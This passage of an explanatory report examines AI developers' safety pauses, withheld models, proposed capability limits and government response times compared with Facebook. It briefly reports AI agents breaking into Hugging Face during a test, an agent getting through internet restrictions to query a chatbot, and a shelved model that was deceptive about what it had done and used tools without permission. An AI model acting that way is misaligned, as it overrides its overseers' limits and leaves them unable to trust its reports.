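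Others doubt the danger or dislike the remedy. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, which might sell fewer chips if the race slowed, said there had been too much alarmism and that companies could choose their own pace. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed independent auditors but wanted to spread AI's benefits faster and keep a handful of companies from controlling the technology.

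Delay does cause harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people who might otherwise have lived would die during a long pause. This is a stronger argument against a general halt than against his own proposal, which would leave existing models available for medical research.

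The argument about China depends partly on how long the delay is. Chinese companies make some of the leading downloadable models, so the four-month gap is a rough guide to how closely they follow. The US could well lose its lead if it paused for a year, but probably not if it delayed by six weeks. Saunders adds that a follower that has benefited from copying the leader may not be able to overtake it, so slowing the leader could slow both. He wants claims about China to be based on evidence, such as which data centers are actually being built.

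Bessent's remark also assumes that losing to China would be as bad as any accident. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that is an enmity of 1, the level at which even a leading team takes the most risk. Saunders also fears an authoritarian state with dangerous AI, but is more afraid of both countries cutting corners on safety to stay ahead.

### Four explanations

Observers have explained the executives' behavior in four main ways, and each predicts something different.

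| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Collective-action problem | Executives ask for rules that bind everyone and rarely make costly sacrifices alone |
| Self-deception | They believe their warnings but keep finding reasons for their own company to continue |
| Marketing | Warnings come when a company needs customers or investors, and products keep arriving on schedule |
| Shaping regulation | They favor rules that burden rivals or that their own companies can control |

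Much of the record fits a collective-action problem, in which each company would prefer that all slow down but loses by slowing alone. Amodei made everything beyond embedded evaluators depend on other companies or governments, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause for the same reason. Anthropic also has a commercial motive to want common rules, since it warned in the prospectus that an accident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry. OpenAI's lobbying fits less well. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to the company's efforts in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. A company that wanted to slow down but feared its rivals should welcome audits that bind them all.

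The timing is some evidence that the warnings are marketing. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and that the second essay came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% the morning the second essay came out, although index funds also had to buy them that day. But marketing can't easily explain why Amodei was working on AI's risks in 2016, long before Anthropic had anything to sell. If the warnings were marketing, we would also expect Anthropic to emphasize the danger when selling its shares, but Mowshowitz found that the prospectus mentions extinction only briefly and makes Anthropic sound as much as possible like a normal business. Altman decided not to list OpenAI in 2026, saying that a listing would be "ill-advised" given safety concerns. That could have been a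 real sacrifice, though some skeptics think OpenAI had financial reasons to wait.

The explanation based on regulation has stronger support. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the federal agency that tests AI models, told the Associated Press that the companies were planning to set their own auditing terms and choose their evaluators, rather than asking for more oversight from that agency. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thinks they are using safety to keep out smaller competitors. But Amodei has repeatedly asked lawmakers to spare small developers that aren't at the frontier, according to Lawfare, and a power to block dangerous releases would affect companies like his first. Such companies may also want clear rules to avoid business disruptions like the one Fortune reports from mid-2026, when export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks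 under a policy with few published rules.

Self-deception is the hardest explanation to test because, from outside, it looks much like an honest change of mind. Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI safety, calls the executives well-meaning people trapped in a race. He said they had always promised to act when their machines crossed some threshold. "Now they're saying, well, maybe that time is now," he told reporters. Saunders thinks people who have spent years building something can't be trusted to judge its dangers.

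The collective-action explanation accounts for more of the record than the others, but they could also be true. A sincere executive can still time an essay to suit a share sale, or prefer the regulation that costs the company least. To show that their concern is sincere and not self-deception, an executive would have to name a danger sign in advance and then stop when it appeared, even if a rival carried on.

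## Models delayed or withheld on safety grounds

AI developers have held back models several times, sometimes giving up weeks of their lead. These decisions are the strongest evidence against the claim that developers are repeating the platform growth race, because a company that cared only about coming first would not give up that time. How much each decision counts as evidence depends on how much the developer gave up, whether the decision followed an incident, who made it, and whether outsiders could check it.

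### What each kind of decision can prevent

A developer can act at four points, and each decision leaves some dangers in place.

| Decision | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before training | Nobody can steal or misuse a model that doesn't exist yet | Existing models stay in use |
| Pause in training | The model can't misbehave during training | Thieves could copy the unfinished model |
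| Limited release | Most people can't misuse the model | The model can escape during tests, and chosen users can leak or misuse it |
| Cancelled release | Customers never receive the model | Staff can still use it or train it further |

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test, so limiting releases would not have stopped them. Delaying or pausing training does more to reduce that kind of danger, but it is harder for outsiders to check than whether a model is on sale, because only the developer knows what its computers are doing.

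### GPT-2 and Mythos

OpenAI announced its text-writing model GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI acted before any incident, and the delay did it little commercial harm because it had no product to sell. Outsiders could eventually test its fears by running the full model. A limited release delays access only until other people can reproduce the model, and two researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full GPT-2 in August.

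Anthropic gave up much more by withholding Mythos. In April 2026 it called the model too dangerous for the public and restricted who could use it. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That is a lot in an industry where the best model typically stays ahead for about seven weeks. Anthropic made the decision before the public knew of any break-in by an AI developer's agents.

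Outsiders could see that Mythos wasn't on general sale, but they couldn't tell when Anthropic would otherwise have released it. Despite the restriction, an unauthorized group gained access on the day of the announcement.

Restricting access to a model can also benefit a company commercially. Anthropic was short of chips in 2026, and serving a few organizations takes far fewer chips than serving everyone. Scarcity can also support a high price, and competitors find it harder to learn from a model they can't use. These advantages would have offset some of the lost sales, though probably not the lost lead. Anthropic's records of its spare computing power in April would show whether it could have offered Mythos to the public.

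### OpenAI's two pauses

On August 18, 2026, about a month after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the trial-and-error training that prepares models for release. It also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until August 28. OpenAI still launched its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in early September, so the pause did not lead to a long absence from the market.

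In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a much smaller incident. An agent had got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by thezvi. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down for safety hurts them competitively.

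Both pauses came after incidents, so they are closer than the Mythos decision to the pattern of fixing problems later. But querying a chatbot does little harm, and OpenAI reacted to what the escape implied about its controls. Acting on a near miss is a real improvement on Facebook, which hired thousands of extra reviewers only after killings had appeared on its live video service.

OpenAI decided on both pauses itself, and at the time no outside evaluators had a lasting presence in the company to confirm what had stopped. It has since published guidelines under which the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve training. thezvi would also require approval from the board and technical staff, so that the power to object isn't limited to one level of management. The guidelines also call for a written argument, before training starts, that the risks are acceptable, though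 OpenAI says it is still working towards a fully rigorous version.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI said on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the models involved in the training pause. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, told the Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. Jain said it was also more likely to proceed with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

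OpenAI made this decision from a weak competitive position, before the public could use the model. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier, and thezvi judged that Anthropic had a clear edge among the most capable models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a company just behind the leader is most tempted to take a risk, but OpenAI chose the more cautious option.

OpenAI gave up less than the word "cancelled" suggests. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI hoped to train the same underlying model further and use it for later versions of GPT-6. Altman told CNBC the decision was part of the "normal course" of business, since the model would not have been good for users. He has a point, because customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work, and competition already encourages companies to fix faults that hurt paying customers. A model that customers loved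 but that endangered other people would better test whether a company will hold back a release for safety.

### Anthropic's announcement of November 30

In his second essay on pacing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and better protection for the model's weights than it had at the time. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

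Anthropic had already done part of the work when the essay came out. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, Constantin reports. It had also set up restricted computing environments to make the weights harder to steal and replaced some outside software with its own, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

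Separately, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that setbacks in launching models led to "costly delays". The scope of the pause is unclear. Business Today reports that it covers only some models, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, three weeks before the essay.

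### How much six weeks costs

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The typical seven-week lead supports his claim if starting pretraining late also delays the release. Anthropic could shorten the release delay by speeding up the later stages of training.

The delay looks smaller when compared with Anthropic's acceleration. METR studied the company from August to October and estimated that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, Anthropic would still make about 1.8 times as much progress as the year before, even if it lost six full weeks. Tech Trenches gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, which would put the result between 1.15 and 2.65 times. Anthropic will lose less than six full weeks of progress because it is continuing smaller-scale research during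 the delay.

Anthropic can still use its chips during the delay. A commenter called Archimedes on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the time on their later training, as part of its normal cycle. Anthropic could also sell the computing power to customers, since it has had more demand than it could serve. The delay then hurts Anthropic mainly by postponing the start of its next model, and much less by tying up money in unused equipment.

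Anthropic's share price is weak evidence about the cost. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the shares closed up 15.9% that day. But index funds had to buy them, and Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) describes rumors over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had used AI to make a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed the rumors, and some experts thought they were overblown.

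### Whether anyone could check

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. The company alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. But before the essay appeared, Anthropic had told investors in its October prospectus that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect the weights from theft. A false statement in the prospectus could bring legal trouble, so even Tech Trenches accepts that the company delayed something.

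The prospectus makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the delay outright, but it doesn't settle whether the delay was a sacrifice. Records of which jobs ran on Anthropic's largest clusters, and of when managers had planned the next pretraining run, would show whether it was. Embedded evaluators could read those records if Anthropic let them, but thezvi notes that developers limit evaluators' access partly to protect their intellectual property. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that an employee could also reveal a fake pause, though staff who spoke up could be risking their jobs.

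### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also introduced a waiting period for its own use of new models. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, though work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds a more capable successor that then builds another, and to give people time to study each model before it helps build the next. Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait.

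The better the new model is, the more progress Anthropic loses by waiting. If the new model would make research 10% faster than the old one, Anthropic loses about 1.4 days of progress by keeping the old one for 14 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, it loses 14 days. The rule therefore has little effect while models improve gradually and more effect if they start to improve in leaps, which is when Amodei fears losing control.

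The possible reduction in risk is also hard to judge. According to Tech Trenches, METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to its use of AI, so the company has found a real way to slow down. Fourteen days may be enough to notice that a model lies often, but not that it behaves well only when it knows people are testing it. The exemption for safety work is also open to dispute, because research that makes a model more reliable can make it more capable too. Anthropic decides what counts as safety work, and Tech Trenches found no commitment in the essay to let anyone check those decisions or to publish a log.

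Some safety researchers want Anthropic to stop much of this work instead of spacing it out. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months, some arguing that it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. On the day Anthropic went public, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement.

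### Whether rivals slowed down too

Google did not visibly slow down. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. Constantin reports that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's progress the day before Amodei's essay announced that his company would wait before using new models to build better ones.

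Chinese developers also kept releasing models rapidly in September, when OpenAI paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, though many of the Chinese models were probably not at the frontier.

However, releases lag behind the decisions that lead to them. A model released in November began training months earlier, and Google could not have responded to a November 30 announcement by withdrawing products already on sale. If Google did decide to delay its next training run, the gap would appear in its releases during 2027. The autumn launches show only that OpenAI's trouble in August and September did not lead Google to hold back what it had ready.

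After OpenAI shelved its model, thezvi suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by releasing no new top models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released one or another company caught up. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in early November. The first Gemini 4 models were out by then, so thezvi's exception may have applied. Even if it did, this is how restraint between two companies breaks down when a third keeps releasing models.

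As Gan's model suggests, most of the danger remains unless one rule binds everyone.

### Pachocki's proposal for a shared limit

On November 22 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on a limit to how capable their models may become, and stay below it until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that Altman backed him.

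The limit would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage it has never seen and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)/*n*.

Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would score 0.69, using natural logarithms. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* give OpenAI's published scores. The probabilities below are calculated from those scores and assume that OpenAI also uses natural logarithms.

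| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Not yet known |

Pachocki expects important new abilities in the last range but doesn't know what they will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. That is a good argument for a limit based on a general score. A test for biological weapons can only reveal a danger that someone thought of, while a falling perplexity is a sign that something new may be coming. Such a limit also ties the pause to progress in safety research, whereas a six-week delay ends whether or not the research has succeeded, unless the company extends it.

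The measure has serious weaknesses, several of which Pachocki lists himself. OpenAI's scores come from its own private code, so other companies can't reproduce them. A model can also become more capable by reasoning for longer, without predicting text any better, so a developer could keep improving its products while staying below the limit. Models divide text into tokens differently, which makes scores per token hard to compare. An independent body could solve some of these problems by testing every model on the same secret text and scoring the results per character. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, which could do this if its members gave it enough independence.

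A shared limit would also let the other developers catch up with the leader, who would stop first, so they could all be level when they lifted the limit. Because close races are the most dangerous kind, developers would need to agree on the next limit before lifting the first.

So far the proposal binds nobody. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that the proposal came with neither an agreement between companies nor a rule in force, and that the range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast, not the ceiling Pachocki wants. The Vanguard USA found no other developer agreeing to it. OpenAI did accept a slight disadvantage by publishing scores that competitors can use to see where it stands, but it has not said at what score it would stop if the others refused.

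### Instagram Kids

Platforms have sometimes held products back too. In 2021 Facebook was building a version of Instagram for children under 13, who are too young for the ordinary app. On September 27 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, announced that the company was pausing the project, and Facebook never launched it.

As with the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, Facebook stopped before this product could harm anyone, and outsiders could easily check that it never appeared. But Facebook acted under heavy pressure. In May, attorneys general from 44 American states and territories had asked it to abandon the plan, and 13 days before the pause the Wall Street Journal had published the company's own research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. Mosseri still defended the idea and said Facebook needed time to win over parents and regulators.

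OpenAI's pause in August also followed a public scandal, so it was similar to Facebook's. The restriction of Mythos was different because Anthropic gave up months of sales and much of its lead without a scandal forcing it to. Anthropic's six-week delay falls between the two. It came after a summer in which Anthropic's own models had broken into other organizations, though no single incident caused it.

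Instagram Kids was a new product for an audience that Facebook wasn't officially serving, so pausing it took nothing away from existing users or advertisers. The leaked research was about the regular Instagram app, which stayed open to teenagers.

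## How quickly governments responded

The fifth premise, that law arrives after a product has become entrenched, is based on cases like Facebook, which had been running for 17 years when the attorneys general wrote to it about Instagram Kids. ChatGPT faced regulators and senators within six months, which seems to count against the premise, but some government responses take much longer than others. Governments can pay attention to a product (for example, by holding a hearing), pass binding rules, or enforce new or existing rules with an order, a ban or a fine.

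### Facebook's first two decades

On November 29, 2011, Facebook settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had deceived its users. Liedtke (2011) reported in *Facebook makes privacy pledge in FTC settlement* that it had more than 800 million users by then. The FTC alleged that Facebook had made friends lists public in December 2009 without warning, and that outside apps could collect information people had limited to their friends if one of those friends used the app.

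Facebook agreed to get users' express consent before overriding their privacy settings, and to have independent audits every two years for 20 years. It did not admit breaking the law, and the deal carried no financial penalty, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Slaps Facebook's Hand Over Privacy Deception* (2011). When the FTC made the order final, one commissioner dissented, partly because Facebook had expressly denied liability.

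Cambridge Analytica later obtained its data in much the same way, through the friends of people who used an app. Zuckerberg first testified before Congress in April 2018 because of that scandal. In July 2019, almost eight years after the 2011 order, the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking it.

The European Union went further with its Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Facebook had to comply from August 2023. The law applied in full from February 2024, according to MediaLaws' *€120 million later*. The European Commission, the EU's executive, issued the first fine on December 5, 2025, ordering Musk's platform X to pay €120 million. It found that X's paid check marks deceived users and that outsiders couldn't examine its advertising properly, according to Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance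 Decision* (2026). PBS's *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* (2025) reports that the investigation took two years.

The Facebook cases under the act were still open in December 2026. On December 3 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had not properly assessed the danger of scam advertisements. Meta "firmly" rejected the finding, according to WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*.

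TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* reports that the threat of a fine led Meta to promise to let people report illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. The same article reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay nearly $16.7 billion to settle a lawsuit by most US states, which had accused it of deliberately designing features that hooked children.

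### ChatGPT's first four years

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that the company had no legal basis for collecting so much of it for training and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT, then restored access about a month later after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company challenged the fine in court. The authority relied on the EU's general privacy law, in effect since 2018, so it did not need a new AI law.

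Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 and proposed an agency that would license the most capable models. China's rules on generative AI took effect that August. Companies offering generative AI services to the public had to keep their output within the state's political limits, and many had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT in China, so the rules applied to its Chinese competitors instead.

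The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but most of its duties took effect later. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, and report serious incidents. The Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2026, when Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work* noted that enforcement had officially started.

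### The intervals

The table gives times in calendar months. Each figure is 12 times the difference between the calendar years, plus or minus the difference between the months. The FTC settlement, for example, came seven years and nine months after Facebook's launch, or 84 + 9 = 93 months.

| Step | Kind of response | Date | Calculation | Months after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: FTC settlement | Enforcement of existing law | November 2011 | 84 + 9 | 93 |
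| Facebook: Zuckerberg's first testimony | Attention | April 2018 | 168 + 2 | 170 |
| Facebook: Digital Services Act applies to it | Binding rules | August 2023 | 228 + 6 | 234 |
| Facebook: first fine under that act, on X | Enforcement | December 2025 | 252 + 10 | 262 |
| ChatGPT: Italy's temporary block | Enforcement of existing law | March 2023 | 12 − 8 | 4 |
| ChatGPT: Altman's Senate testimony | Attention | May 2023 | 12 − 6 | 6 |
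| ChatGPT: China's rules take effect | Binding rules, for rivals | August 2023 | 12 − 3 | 9 |
| ChatGPT: AI Act enters into force | Law with most duties delayed | August 2024 | 24 − 3 | 21 |
| ChatGPT: duties for general-purpose models | Binding rules | August 2025 | 36 − 3 | 33 |
| ChatGPT: powers to enforce those duties | Enforcement possible | August 2026 | 48 − 3 | 45 |

Governments responded faster to ChatGPT than to Facebook on every measure. Measured from launch, Congress heard from OpenAI's chief executive about 28 times sooner than from Facebook's, and the EU's special rules arrived about seven times sooner. The first figure overstates the difference in government attention, because Facebook had sent other executives to Congress before Zuckerberg appeared, and Canada's privacy commissioner had published a critical report on the company in July 2009, 65 months after its launch.

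Regulators can also take years to fine a company after gaining the power to do so. If the Commission had opened an AI Act case in August 2026 and taken two years, as it did with X, its first fine would come 69 months after ChatGPT's launch. That would be slow for an industry that releases models so often, but much faster than the 262 months in Facebook's case.

Response times may also be better measured in users than in months, because ChatGPT grew so quickly. Facebook had 800 million users when it settled with the FTC. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million when Italy acted, but it had between 400 million and 800 million weekly users when the EU's duties began in August 2025, and over a billion when the Commission gained its enforcement powers. By this measure, the EU's rules reached ChatGPT at around the same stage as the FTC's order reached Facebook. However, ChatGPT's users can leave more easily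 than Facebook's, so it is less entrenched at the same number of users.

### Other starting points

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The original text mostly regulated particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and had no special rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers worked out most of those rules after ChatGPT's launch. They could move quickly because they were amending a bill already halfway through the legislative process.

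Large language models are also older than ChatGPT. Starting the count from earlier OpenAI models makes governments look slower:

| Starting point | Months to Italy's block | Months to the EU's duties | Months to enforcement powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | 4 | 33 | 45 |
| GPT-3, June 2020 | 33 | 62 | 74 |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | 49 | 78 | 90 |

Few members of the public used GPT-2 or GPT-3, so it would have been strange for a privacy regulator to block them. But Facebook also started small, and most people couldn't join until September 2006. Counting from then shortens the gap before its FTC settlement to 62 months and the gap before the Digital Services Act to 203 months.

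The comparison least favorable to AI regulators counts from GPT-2 for AI and from 2006 for Facebook. On that count, the first major action took 49 months for AI and 62 for Facebook, a small difference, while special rules took 78 months for AI and 203 for Facebook. The figure for Facebook is still 140 months if the EU's 2018 privacy law, rather than the Digital Services Act, is treated as the first serious rulebook for platforms. The finding that binding rules came sooner for AI is therefore robust, but the much more striking gap in early action depends heavily on counting from ChatGPT's release.

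### Who answers for a chatbot's words

American law gave platforms a protection that AI developers may not have. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 forbids courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Someone defamed by a Facebook user, for example, can usually sue the user but not Facebook. Courts dismissed many claims against platforms on this ground without examining how the platforms' products worked, which removed one source of pressure on the companies.

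A chatbot composes its own sentences. Under Section 230, anyone who helps create or develop information counts as its provider, so OpenAI seems to be responsible for what ChatGPT writes. The opposing argument is that a model reworks other people's text at a user's request, much as a search engine displays extracts from websites. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law as members of the House, have said that it does not cover chatbot output.

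Their view is more persuasive when a chatbot invents an accusation than when it quotes one from a newspaper. If courts accept it, lawsuits such as those over teenagers' deaths could constrain AI developers before Congress does.

### Promises and orders in Washington

In the United States, early attention led mostly to voluntary promises from developers. Leading developers made safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's launch. That October, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training and share safety test results. Neither issuing nor revoking the order required Congress, and Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months later.

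Under a new executive order in June 2026, the Trump administration set up voluntary testing of models before release. Both supporters and opponents of regulation criticized it for showing the details only to a few companies. Transformer reports that the framework encouraged companies to share a model only when it was nearly ready for release, and that their own staff had to stop using the model once it was shared. A developer could avoid that inconvenience by having its staff use an earlier, less safe version.

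Trump and six technology companies signed another voluntary agreement, the White House accord, on September 29, 2026. The companies accepted internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee, but the accord has no legal force. On December 3 officials met the companies to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire an auditor by December 31 and to "aim" for their board committees to meet by the end of January.

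The accord's dates make it easier to check than earlier promises. But each company hires its own auditor, and a company that misses a date faces at most criticism, as Google did when its Gemini 2.5 Pro report came late. Facebook also hired its own auditors under the FTC's 2011 order, but the agency could take action against Facebook for violating the order.

### State laws and the fight over overriding them

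American states have gone further than Congress. California's law on safety frameworks, which also requires large developers to report serious incidents, took effect in January 2026, 38 months after ChatGPT's launch. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, 50 months after the launch. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had helped pass both, along with a transparency law in Illinois, SB 315, early that year. He argued that transparency was no longer enough and that frontier models should have to pass technical tests, as aircraft do.

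These laws mostly require companies to describe and report what they do. A developer could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. The laws are still the main American rules on frontier models, so it matters a great deal whether Congress overrides them.

In 2025, a Senate draft bill would have stopped states from passing AI laws for ten years. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that Amodei opposed the freeze because AI was developing too fast for one that long. Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In 2026, a House draft called the Great American AI Act proposed a three-year freeze, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it.

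The White House has also fought state bills directly. In February 2026 it told Utah's Senate majority leader that a bill by Doug Fiefia, a fellow Republican, was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia's bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A state House committee had approved it without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote.

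The strongest reason for one federal rule is that a company can't easily run one model under fifty different laws. A commentary in Fortune (2026) warned that the dispute over whether to override state laws was drawing attention away from writing the federal rule itself. In its markup of OpenAI's 2026 legislative proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found the same imbalance, noting that OpenAI specified the override far more fully than the tests, thresholds and assessors that would replace the state laws. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposed any override unless the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal.

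*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported in July that the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would introduce audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. The original version would have barred states from imposing their own duties on the same subjects, which are the core of the laws they have passed. By late November, Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

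### The proposals of November 30, 2026

In the essay that announced Anthropic's training delay, Amodei asked Congress for five things, which UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) sets out:

1. Developers would assess a model's risks before training it and before using it internally, and report serious incidents publicly.
2. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and a regulator could block a dangerous one.
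3. Every frontier developer would have to admit the embedded evaluators he proposed in September, who would work much as bank supervisors do.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one, and an agency could extend the wait.
5. Developers could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without adequate safeguards.

Lotz reported that he also wanted the law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further. Altman and Brockman's essay, published hours later, proposed that a company show it can handle the risks at one level of capability before moving to the next. UA.News points out that they did not explain what the government would do or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. Without those details, their proposal resembles the voluntary commitments of 2023.

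Some members of Congress who replied wanted much more. Representative Greg Casar wrote that evening, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he and Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligent AI permanently and to pause advanced development until federal rules exist. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project objected that regulators can't yet reliably tell how dangerous a model is, so approving models one at a time could give risky ones official endorsement.

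Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a policy group, agreed with much of the essay but doubted that Anthropic would act on it. He said the only federal bill the company had supported, an industry draft leaked in October, would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block models. One of Anthropic's top lobbyists promised to revise it, UA.News reports. Bullock proposed testing Anthropic by writing the strong bill Amodei describes and seeing whether the company backs it.

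*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The White House had rejected a slowdown in September, when Trump said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The White House's meeting on the accord, three days after Amodei's new essay, suggests that it still preferred voluntary measures.

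Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, but Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, found Congress divided and inactive. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that the November elections improved the chances of a law. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice.

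Those majorities can't pass a strong law alone. Ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, so Democrats would need four Republicans. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) adds that a bill must survive a presidential veto, which he expects to favor lighter rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate if everyone votes.

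### Whether social media taught governments to hurry

Some lawmakers had social media in mind when they considered AI. At Altman's hearing in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that Congress had missed its chance to act on social media and should not do the same with AI. Before Fiefia wrote his AI bill, he wrote a Utah law that will let people move their social media data to rival services.

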